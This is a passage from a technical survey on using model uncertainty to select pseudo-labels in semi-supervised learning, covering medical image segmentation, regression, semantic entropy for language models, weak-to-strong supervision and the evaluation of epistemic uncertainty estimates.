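*Improving Pseudo-labelling and Enhancing Robustness for Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2024) uses both model uncertainty, to choose pseudo-labels, and model averaging, to reduce overfitting. Its training data come from several sources that differ from one another and from the test data, a setting in which the model's confidence is especially badly calibrated.

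### Masking parts of a medical scan

In segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image, or every voxel (a small cube of space) of a three-dimensional scan, so a method can keep a scan and ignore only its uncertain parts. This is useful because most of a scan is easy to label, and errors concentrate at the edges of organs.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Self-ensembling Model for Semi-supervised 3D Left Atrium Segmentation*, outline one chamber of the heart in magnetic resonance scans. Their teacher is an exponential moving average of the student, as in Mean Teacher. For each scan it makes eight passes with dropout on and random noise added to the input. The entropy $u_v$ of the averaged prediction at voxel $v$ serves as the uncertainty. The student learns to match the teacher only where this entropy is below a limit $H$:

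$$\mathcal L_c=\frac{\sum_v\mathbb 1[u_v<H]\,\lVert f'_v-f_v\rVert^2}{\sum_v\mathbb 1[u_v<H]},$$

where $f'_v$ and $f_v$ are the predictions of teacher and student. Each voxel thus has a weight of either 0 or 1, so the method is a fine-grained filter rather than a gradual weighting.

With two classes, this entropy depends only on the averaged confidence, so the rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold. The entropy limit starts at three quarters of the maximum, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.79, and rises to the maximum, where it excludes only voxels with a probability of exactly 0.50. The filter therefore matters mostly early in training.

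Yu and colleagues trained on 80 scans, 16 of them labeled. They report the Dice score, twice the volume shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their volumes:

| Method | Labeled scans | Unlabeled scans | Dice score | Boundary error (voxels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with dropout | 16 | 0 | 86.03% | 14.26 |
| Self-training | 16 | 64 | 86.92% | 9.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 16 | 64 | 88.23% | 10.64 |
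| Mean Teacher with the uncertainty mask | 16 | 64 | 88.88% | 7.32 |
| Network with dropout | 80 | 0 | 91.14% | 5.75 |

The boundary error is the distance between the predicted and true surfaces, excluding the worst 5% of points. The mask accounts for 0.65 of the 2.85 points by which the method beats training on the labeled scans alone, and Mean Teacher provides the rest. The improvement in boundary error looks larger but is fragile. When Yu and colleagues kept the mask but applied the matching loss only to the unlabeled scans, the Dice score hardly changed, but the boundary error rose to 10.04. They don't report the spread between runs, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

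The idea became popular in medical imaging. *Competitive Ensembling Teacher-Student Framework for Semi-Supervised Left Atrium MRI Segmentation* (2023) cites a "tripled-uncertainty guided" mean teacher from 2021 and a method in which uncertainty guides consistency training. *Exploring Probabilistic Models for Semi-supervised Learning* (Wang, 2023) replaces the dropout passes with a neural process, which represents uncertainty by drawing random vectors in a small part of the network instead of randomly masking weights. In Wang's experiments on segmenting ordinary photographs and street scenes, this was faster than dropout and gave more accurate segmentations and better uncertainty estimates. A separate method for medical scans, which keeps dropout but adds a model of how the scans arise, beat earlier methods on four measures.

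### Weighting numerical pseudo-labels

In regression, the network predicts a number, such as a person's age from a photograph. There is no class probability to compare with a threshold, so uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels*, assume that each pseudo-label $\hat y_j$ has its own noise variance $\sigma_j^2$. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the variance differs between examples.) The loss on the unlabeled examples is then

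$$\mathcal L_u=\sum_j\left[\frac{(\hat y_j-f_\theta(x_j))^2}{\sigma_j^2}+\log\sigma_j^2\right].$$

The loss divides the squared error by the variance, so a large variance reduces the influence of a pseudo-label. It also adds the logarithm of the variance, which penalizes assigning a large variance to every example. Suppose the pseudo-label is 40 years and the network predicts 30. The example adds 100 to the loss if the variance is 1, but only 1 + 4.6 = 5.6 if the variance is 100.

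A second network can be trained to output the variances using the same loss, but it learns to discount every example with a large error, because for a fixed error the loss is lowest when $\sigma_j^2$ equals the squared error. The loss does not distinguish between two possible causes of a large error that Sun and colleagues point out. Either the pseudo-label is wrong and the first network's prediction is nearly right, or the pseudo-label is right and the first network still has something to learn.

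They separate the cases with labeled data. At each step, the main network takes a trial update using the current variances. The small variance network then changes so that the updated main network would do better on a different batch of labeled examples. To see the effect, write $g_{\text{in}}$ for the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\text{out}}$ for the gradient on the labeled batch and $\alpha$ for the step size. The labeled loss after the update is approximately

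$$\mathcal L_{\text{out}}(\theta-\alpha g_{\text{in}})\approx\mathcal L_{\text{out}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\langle g_{\text{in}},g_{\text{out}}\rangle.$$

The loss falls most when the two gradients point the same way. A pseudo-label therefore gets more weight if training on it moves the network in a direction that also helps on labeled examples. This guidance may weaken when the main network has memorized its few labels, because $g_{\text{out}}$ is then close to zero.

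On IMDB-WIKI, a collection of portraits with ages, Sun and colleagues measured the average error in years, with 5% or 10% of the images labeled:

| Method | 5% labeled | 10% labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 10.17 | 9.25 |
| SimRegMatch (filter by dropout variance) | 9.91 | 9.11 |
| Pseudo-labels with equal weights | 9.51 | 8.86 |
| Learned variances, one joint loss | 9.91 | 9.56 |
| Learned variances, guided by labeled data | 9.18 | 8.54 |

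Learning the variances with one joint loss did worse than giving every pseudo-label the same weight, and with 10% of the labels it did worse than ignoring the unlabeled images. The guided version did best, but its advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. With 20% of the labels it did almost the same as Mean Teacher (8.17 versus 8.19 years), and on another set of portraits a different method did slightly better.

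Sun and colleagues train a single network and learn the weights from labeled data, so these variances do not estimate parameter uncertainty. UST, by contrast, weights texts by the variance across networks sampled with dropout. Their comparison includes two methods with a distribution over models or functions. SimRegMatch, which accepts pseudo-labels with a low variance across dropout passes, did worse than equal weighting on IMDB-WIKI, although it differs from that baseline in other ways too. Each of its training steps took 548 milliseconds, against 92 for the guided method. A method that places a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, on top of a network did better on a task of scoring the similarity of two sentences, coming second with 5% of the labels and first with 20%.

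## Self-training language models on sampled answers

The methods so far choose from a fixed list of classes or predict a number, but a large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out that the probability of one wording therefore reflects both variation in language and uncertainty about the meaning. Sampling parameters also takes more compute. UST and UPET could use dropout passes because their models had at most a few hundred million parameters, but a deep ensemble of a model with billions of parameters requires training that model several times. Most researchers instead keep the parameters fixed, sample several answers from one model and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability.

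### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy*, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), measures this agreement. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups. A separate language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Seven answers have one meaning, two have another and one has a third. The semantic entropy is

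$$-(0.7\log 0.7+0.2\log 0.2+0.1\log 0.1)\approx 0.80\text{ nats}.$$

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and $\log 10\approx 2.30$ nats if we ignored meaning and all ten wordings differed.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, show which kind of uncertainty this is. Let $p_w$ be the distribution over meanings for the model in use, with parameters $w$, and let $\tilde w$ be a draw from the posterior. The total uncertainty is

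$$\mathbb E_{\tilde w}\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(p_w,p_{\tilde w})\bigr]=H(p_w)+\mathbb E_{\tilde w}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,p_{\tilde w})\bigr],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the semantic entropy, which depends on $w$ alone, and the second is the epistemic part, which requires other plausible parameters. For example, suppose the model in use gives meaning A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, and an equally plausible model gives the reverse. The semantic entropy is only 0.06 nats, while the epistemic term is 2.25. Ten answers from the model in use would all mean A nine times out of ten.

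Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If each answer were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change the shares in the ten-answer example to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.35 nats with the same parameters. Small samples add further error, because a meaning with probability 0.1 is missing from about 35% of ten-answer samples. Aichberger and colleagues reduce this problem by steering the model toward answers with different meanings and then correcting for the steering.

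*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies this measure only to arbitrary errors, meaning those that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one. The paper distinguishes these errors from ones that a model repeats every time, for instance because its training data contain a common misconception. Repeated errors are more dangerous in self-training because they pass any filter based on agreement among sampled answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) still describes them as difficult to identify.

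### Selecting reasoning by agreement

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (He, Liu and Sanchez, 2026) uses semantic entropy to select model-written reasoning for unlabeled questions. Its method, Semi-CoT, has the model write $K$ chains of thought (step-by-step reasoning that ends in an answer) for each question. It divides the semantic entropy of the final answers by $\log K$, so that the score lies between 0 and 1, and accepts the question if the score is at most $\delta$. The ten-answer example scores 0.35. Semi-CoT uses the majority answer as the pseudo-label and the shortest chain that leads to it as the reasoning.

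Semi-CoT stores the accepted questions in a bank. To answer a test question, it places a few examples from the bank before the question in the prompt. The model's weights never change, so the experiment tests the quality of the pseudo-labels but not whether a model can learn from them over several rounds.

The theoretical argument starts with a lemma that if the score is at most $\delta$, the majority answer has a share of at least $K^{-\delta}$. The entropy is an average of the terms $-\log p_i$, and each term is at least $-\log p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest share, so the entropy is also at least $-\log p_{\max}$. In the ten-answer example, the lemma guarantees a share of at least 0.45, while the actual share is 0.70. A program can count the votes directly, so the lemma adds little beyond converting an entropy threshold into a minimum share.

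Linking agreement to correctness requires assuming that the majority answer never becomes more likely to be right as entropy increases. If that holds, filtering out high-entropy questions cannot lower the expected accuracy of the pseudo-labels. But this assumption is close to the conclusion itself, and it would fail for a model with many consistent misconceptions. The researchers acknowledge that low entropy doesn't prove an answer right, and that a right answer can follow from invalid reasoning, which the filter does not check.

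They tested Semi-CoT on four sets of mathematics questions, with a tenth of each set labeled:

| Dataset | Unlabeled questions accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Accuracy: one chain | Accuracy: majority vote | Accuracy: Semi-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (50 questions) | 35 of 45 | 97.1% | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| SVAMP (100) | 81 of 90 | 96.3% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| GSM8K (100) | 81 of 90 | 91.4% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
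| MultiArith (100) | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gains on SVAMP and GSM8K amount to one or two questions, as does the loss on AQuA. The accepted answers are highly accurate, but the model's accuracy is also high without any filter. The labeled and unlabeled questions add up to the size of each test, so the tests apparently reuse them, and the majority vote gives a rough baseline. Compared with that baseline, the filter raised accuracy by about 11 points on AQuA but only two on GSM8K, where seven of the 81 accepted answers were wrong. Choosing examples that share words with the test question worked no better than choosing them at random.

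### When training on consensus answers lowers accuracy

Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model on its own sampled answers. The task was to read attributes, such as the pattern of a suitcase, from product photographs. After training on 627 labels written by a commercial model, the vision-language model wrote seven reasoning chains for each attribute of 5,000 unlabeled products. Kulkarni used the most common answer as the label and kept only the cases in which more than half of the chains gave that answer. Kulkarni then trained the model on the chains that gave the majority answer and repeated the process with newly generated labels, which lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 66.5%.

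Kulkarni also used the sampled chains in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The preferred text was a chain that reached the consensus, and the rejected text was one that did not. This raised accuracy to 85.7%. The gap widened as Kulkarni added unlabeled products:

| Unlabeled products | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
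|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consensus chains | 78.5% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| DPO | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.7% |

Kulkarni suggests that a small model writes very similar chains, so training on them concentrates its probability on the same few tokens, an effect called model collapse. This would reinforce early mistakes and make the consensus reflect the model's biases. The explanation fits the table, where consensus training helps at first and then hurts. It would also help explain why other researchers got good results from the same procedure with larger models. But Kulkarni doesn't report how varied the chains were.

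The two versions also train on different examples. DPO needs a chain that departs from the consensus, so seven identical answers provide no training pair, while a split of four to three provides three. A mistake that the model makes every time therefore never enters DPO's training. When Kulkarni required more than 80% agreement, which left only splits of six to one, DPO reached 82.5%, compared with 85.7% at the 50% threshold. Moderately disputed examples were useful here, unlike the hardest examples in most of the UST experiments. Because both the loss and the examples differed, the comparison doesn't show which of them prevented the decline.

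Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, add a safeguard against accumulating errors. Their method, HaDola, starts with human labels for 5% of the data, including how sure each person was. In each round, the previous model labels new examples, and HaDola keeps a pseudo-label only if its training gradient points in roughly the same direction as the average gradient on the human-labeled examples, much like the guided weights for regression described earlier. It also tries to drop examples that people would find uncertain, because Lan and colleagues found that these contributed little to accuracy or lowered it. HaDola matched or beat the baselines with less training data. It uses the annotators' uncertainty, not uncertainty about the model's parameters.

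### Comparing different models

Comparing several models can reveal an error that one model repeats. *CoE* (2026) points out that semantic entropy cannot detect disagreement between two models if each always repeats its own answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use existing models of similar size from different companies instead of training an ensemble. They measure a model's aleatoric uncertainty as one minus the average similarity among its own answers, and its total uncertainty as one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. The epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric. If a model always gives the same answer, and the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to it, its aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and its total and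 epistemic uncertainties are both 0.6.

When both used ten sampled answers, the total separated right from wrong answers better than self-agreement did on all ten tasks, averaged over five models. Separation was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, and the largest gain was 0.15. For GPT-4o on short factual questions, this chance rose from 0.59 with self-agreement to 0.70 with the total. Among the 5% of cases where a model agreed with itself most, models disagreed with each other clearly more on wrong answers than on right ones.

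The method works less well for tasks with many good answers, such as writing summaries, because models then give different answers even when they are right. Models trained on similar data may also make the same errors. The models differ in their training data and design, so they are not draws from one posterior. Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether the score detects errors, but not whether it selects good training examples.

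### Ensembles of small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it practical to vary at least some parameters. It freezes a pretrained model and trains a small correction for some of its weight matrices, written as the product of two thin matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction has 65,536. Training several such adapters from different random starts gives an ensemble that shares one frozen model. Researchers sometimes treat its members as approximate draws from a posterior over the corrections, but the members share any mistake from the frozen weights that the adapters don't correct. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even ensembles limited to fine-tuning need access to the weights, which companies often withhold.

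Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, use an adapter ensemble to choose which examples a larger model should train on. They train five adapters on GPT-2, a small and old language model, for two passes over 52,000 instructions with responses. For each example they record the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly the example pushes the adapter to change. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average gradient sizes in the first and second pass and $V_2$ is the variance across adapters in the second, the score is approximately

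$$\frac{G_1-G_2}{G_1}\cdot\frac{1}{V_2}.$$

An example whose gradient falls from 4 to 2 with a variance of 0.1 scores 5. One whose gradient falls from 4 to 1 with a variance of 0.5 scores only 1.5, although the adapters learned more from it.

Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the best 5% to 15% of the examples. AI judges rated the results at least as good as those of random selection and of a competing filter in 19 of 24 settings. Leaving out the variance usually lowered the ratings, which suggests that disagreement among adapters helps. People preferred models trained on 10% of the data to models trained on all of it in 44 cases against 37 for one dataset and in 49 against 43 for the other. These margins are small enough to be chance. The examples already have responses, so the experiment is about choosing training data in general, not about pseudo-labels.

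### Several weak supervisors for a stronger model

Human labels are also scarce when answers are hard to judge. In weak-to-strong training, researchers simulate this by letting a small model, which stands in for people, label data for a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) includes a version in which the student trains partly on its own predictions:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(x),f_w(x)\bigr)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\bigr).$$

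Here $f(x)$ is the student's prediction, $f_w(x)$ is the weak model's label, $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction converted to a definite class, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is self-training, which risks confirmation bias. Researchers at OpenAI found that adding this term can considerably improve the student's performance.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2024) uses several weak models at once as supervisors. The student outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. For a weak label of class $k$, the main loss is $\log\alpha_0-\log\alpha_k$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the numbers. This equals the ordinary log loss for a predicted probability of $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, so outputs of (9,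 1) and (90, 10) have the same loss, and only an added penalty on misleading evidence distinguishes them. The method is Bayesian about the opinions supervisors might hold, but it has no posterior over any model's weights.

The student had about seven billion parameters, and the five weak models had about one billion each. On a test of whether answers to science questions are right, the weak models' accuracy was between 68.5% and 73.1%, and the student reached 89.8% with true labels. With weak labels, it did as follows:

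| Supervision | Weak labels only | Weak labels and the student's own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weak model | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five models, weighted sum of their losses | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five models, reliability inferred from agreement | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Five models, Bayesian method | 83.1% | 86.6% |

The Bayesian method did better only when combined with self-training, where it led by 1.1 points, about twice the spread between runs. Results were similar on a test of extracting details from spoken commands.

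Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead select among the weak labels. They train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is right, using a labeled dataset from a different source. They then train the student on the examples with the highest predicted reliability. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

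| How the training examples were chosen | OLMo 2: 1B teacher, 13B student | Qwen3: 0.6B teacher, 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| At random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Teacher's confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Agreement of two teachers | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Learned trust score | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Agreement between two teachers helped in one case but did worse than random selection in the other. The learned score did almost as well as true labels in both cases. However, it needs labeled questions in the same format, and it became less reliable when moved to a different one, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

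Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that agreement among supervisors is not enough, in general, to choose the best weights for them. If three supervisors estimate a quantity as 10, 11 and 12, their disagreement is the same whether the true value is 11 or 20, so it does not reveal an error they all share. The supervisors' usefulness also depends on which of their errors the student can absorb. In one example, two possible worlds look identical in all unlabeled data, but the best weights for two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. A few correct labels can resolve this ambiguity, because with $m$ supervisors the best weights depend on at most $m-1$ unknown quantities, however large the student is. The proofs cover squared loss and students that learn linearly from their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

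### Reward models and doubtful judgments

A reward model scores a language model's output and guides its further training. Process reward models score every step of the reasoning, so they need many more labels than models that score only the final answer. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained one for questions such as whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another. They had a language model write 351,000 reasoning chains. Other language models judged each step, and the team also measured how often sampled continuations reached the known final answer. A majority vote determined each step's label.

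Their reliability score for a step is one minus the variance of its labels. Since the labels are 0 or 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.84, and an even split still scores 0.75. They also average this score over the 20 most similar steps. This average measures whether the supervisors agree about each of those steps, but not whether the steps have the same label. A step that every supervisor calls wrong can therefore count as reliable on both scores even if every supervisor calls the similar steps right.

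Chan and colleagues sort the steps into four groups by whether each of two scores is high or low, and select chains so that the groups are about equally common. Keeping only the most reliable steps would favor the easiest chains, which consist mostly of steps on which agreement is trivial. They report competitive performance with fewer labeled steps. Their error bound assumes that the reliability score equals the probability that the label is right, which is false if the judges share a misconception about a gene.

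Disagreement can also determine how much a preference counts in training. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes multiplying the strength of a preference by $e^{-\lambda u}$, where $u$ measures how much one AI annotator's ratings change between prompts and $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter. With $\lambda=2$ and $u=0.5$, the preference keeps 37% of its strength. The paper does not test the idea exhaustively.

### Uncertainty that context can reduce

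Adapters represent doubt about the weights, but a language model may also be uncertain because a question is ambiguous or a document is missing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should include everything that an available experiment could reduce. An experiment may be a clarifying question, a retrieved document or a different prompt. If $C$ is the added context, the reducible part is

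$$H\bigl[p(Y\mid x)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{C}\,H\bigl[p(Y\mid x,C)\bigr].$$

This is the mutual information score with context in place of parameters. Suppose someone asks who won the final without naming the tournament, and a model's answers split evenly between two teams, giving a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats. If naming the tournament makes every answer the same, all 0.69 nats were reducible, even though the weights did not change.

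Researchers disagree about what to call this difference. Hou and colleagues computed it for clarified questions and called it aleatoric, because the ambiguity lies in the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that uncertainty is not irreducible if the user can remove it by answering a question.

On this view, a self-training method could add context to a question with high semantic entropy and sample again, whereas Semi-CoT discards such questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose the framework for deployed models and don't test it in self-training. The measure also relies on the model's own answers, so it is zero if the model gives the same wrong answer whatever the context.

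## Whether the uncertainty estimates measure what they claim to

Selecting pseudo-labels by disagreement helps only if sampled networks disagree more on the examples that the teacher gets wrong. The selection rule determines how accurate the estimates must be. Loh and colleagues accept a preset share of each batch, starting with the lowest variance, so they need only a good ordering of the examples. UPS rejects a positive label if its standard deviation exceeds 0.05, so a good ordering is not enough, and 0.05 has to indicate the same level of uncertainty for every network and dataset.

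### Tests without a true value

Researchers can check a large network's predictions against labels, but no dataset contains the true posterior needed to check its uncertainty estimates. They therefore judge the estimates by how well they work in other tasks, such as active learning, selective prediction, and out-of-distribution detection. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs unlike the training data, such as images of house numbers given to a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles.

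Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out a different best possible score for each task. For out-of-distribution detection, it is how common the input is among unfamiliar data divided by how common it is in the training data, which doesn't depend on labels. For active learning, it is the expected drop in error over all inputs after retraining with the new label. For selective prediction, it is the expected loss on the input itself, including loss due to noise. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at another. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, add that a method can do well for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

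Selective prediction is the closest match to choosing pseudo-labels, since in both cases it matters whether the predicted class is right.

### Shifted data and sharpened posteriors

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the accuracy and calibration of many methods on inputs that differ from the training data. Deep ensembles consistently did better than the others as the difference grew, according to the summary in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). This is a reason to average several networks, but calibration concerns the actual values of the averaged confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the networks' disagreement ranks examples correctly.

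Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised a more basic doubt. They sampled networks by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the parameter settings and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The averaged predictions were systematically worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved significantly when they sharpened the posterior,

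$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta\mid D)^{1/T},\qquad T<1,$$

an effect that researchers call the cold posterior effect. With $T=1/2$, sharpening amounts to counting both the labels and the prior twice.

In the earlier example with two hypotheses, this sharpening changes their weights from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.94 and 0.06. For the image with predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the standard deviation falls from 0.24 to 0.14. A fixed limit of 0.20 would therefore reject the image under the ordinary posterior and accept it under the sharpened one. The order of the images stays the same because sharpening multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, but the order can change when there are more than two hypotheses.

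Later work attributed much of the cold posterior effect to the experimental setup. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose samples approach exact posterior draws as it runs longer. Without any sharpening, the posterior predicted better than ordinary training and better than an ensemble of 50 networks. They attributed the effect to data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each image. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with any one of the three factors in its title. Curation fits the argument by Aitchison described earlier. If a dataset keeps an image only when two annotators agree, the probability that both choose class $y$ is $p_y^2$, which is the ordinary likelihood sharpened with $T=1/2$.

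*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect appears only if the Bayesian model underfits its data. On this view, sharpening the posterior compensates for a misspecified model, and Bayesian averaging itself is not at fault. FixMatch and UPS get their best results on curated images with strong augmentation, and curation and augmentation can each produce the effect. The unsharpened posterior is probably too wide in these settings, so its absolute spread is a poor guide to how uncertain the model should be.

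### Estimates that overlap, and estimates that shrink

If epistemic and aleatoric estimates order examples in the same way, measuring them separately adds nothing to selection. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods on ImageNet and found none that gave separate estimates of the two in practice. Paplhám and colleagues report that the rank correlations between the two estimates in this benchmark were at least 0.78, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones.

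Paplhám and colleagues object that the true noise and the true error due to imperfect knowledge may also be correlated, since a network tends to make its mistakes on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty human labels each, they measured a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two. The high correlation between the estimates may therefore be accurate. Even so, selecting by mutual information will choose much the same images as selecting by expected entropy.

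The size of the estimates also depends on the size of the network. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) considers several ensembles, each treated as one model. As the ensembles grow, their averaged predictions converge, so the disagreement between them vanishes even though their members still disagree. For example, four networks give the disputed image probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.23. Averaging the first two predictions, and separately the last two, gives two models with predictions of 0.99 and 0.61, and the mutual information falls from 0.32 to 0.14 nats. Kirsch suspects that a wide network does something similar internally, by averaging over many units.

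Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and varied their width. As the networks got wider, mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy hardly changed. The ranking of images by mutual information did not get worse, and the detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly. When 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 were grouped into ever larger sub-ensembles, however, detection slowly got worse. A limit on mutual information tuned on a small network will therefore accept more examples with a larger one, whether or not the larger network is more accurate, but the effect on ranking varies.

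Kirsch recovered much of the lost disagreement by finding ten different sub-networks inside one wide network. This fits the explanation but, as Kirsch says, doesn't prove it. Sub-models taken from pretrained residual networks, a common type of image classifier, ordered ImageNet-type images better overall than the single network did, but had worse calibration error throughout.

### Measuring regret with repeated human labels

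Paplhám and colleagues replace the stand-in tasks with a direct measure of what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to predict. The regret of a prediction is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. With log loss, it is

$$E^*(x)=\sum_c p^*_c\log\frac{p^*_c}{q_c},$$

where $p^*$ contains the true class probabilities and $q$ the predicted ones. Mutual information is the regret that a Bayesian learner expects, averaged over its posterior, so it is natural to ask whether it identifies the actual regret.

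Estimating $p^*$ takes many labels per image, so the study uses ten datasets in which several people labeled each image. They are CIFAR-10H (the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty labels per image), eight collections on subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy, and APPA-REAL (face photographs with several people's guesses of each person's age). If the annotators split evenly between cat and dog and the network predicts an even split, the regret is zero, even though a pseudo-label of either class would contradict half of the labels. If all the annotators say "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the regret is 0.60 nats.

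To score a method, Paplhám and colleagues sort the test images from most to least certain and compute the average regret of the first image, the first two, the first three and so on. They then take the mean of these averages and rescale it so that 0 means sorting by the true regret and 1 means random order. For example, if three images have regrets of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the ideal order gives running averages of 0, 0.05 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.083, and random order gives 0.20. A method that swaps the first two images gets 0.117, which rescales to 0.29. The measure tests only how well the uncertainty estimates rank the images, not their absolute values.

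The table shows results for seven of the 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, with each method's rank among the 14 in parentheses. Lower is better for regret, and higher is better for the last two columns:

| Method | Regret, log loss | Regret, squared loss | Detecting unfamiliar images | Active learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 (1) | 0.264 (13) | 0.861 (5) | 0.807 (3) |
| SWAG | 0.246 (2) | 0.145 (1) | 0.822 (11) | 0.798 (4) |
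| Last-layer Laplace | 0.476 (7) | 0.186 (6) | 0.872 (4) | 0.775 (8) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 (8) | 0.163 (4) | 0.902 (1) | 0.831 (1) |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.540 (10) | 0.214 (8) | 0.834 (8) | 0.786 (5) |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.557 (12) | 0.225 (9) | 0.837 (7) | 0.777 (6) |
| NatPN | 1.858 (14) | 1.820 (14) | 0.256 (14) | 0.725 (11) |

Evidential networks and NatPN output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass, and SWAG samples weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights visited during training. Deep ensembles ranked first at detecting unfamiliar images and at active learning, but eighth at ordering images by log-loss regret. The ranking of methods on regret had a rank correlation of at most 0.18 with either of the other two rankings. Two runs with different seeds gave regret rankings with a correlation of 0.93, so chance does not explain the low correlations on this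 dataset. Three of the eight smaller datasets had regret rankings too unstable to compare.

Ranking first does not make the evidential network a good teacher, because the rescaling discards the size of the errors. Before rescaling, its regret was the worst of the 14 methods, at 0.81 compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. Its accuracy was 90.3%, compared with the ensemble's 95.9%.

For pseudo-labels, the most useful comparison in the study is between scores from the same networks. With log loss, total uncertainty ordered the images at least as well as the epistemic estimate for every one of the 14 methods, whether the target was the regret or the whole expected loss. For the deep ensemble, the figures for expected loss were 0.461 with total uncertainty and 0.495 with mutual information. The gap was much larger when only the predicted class counted:

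| Method | Expected error, disagreement | Expected error, averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.291 | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.616 | 0.275 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.922 | 0.336 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.981 | 0.315 |

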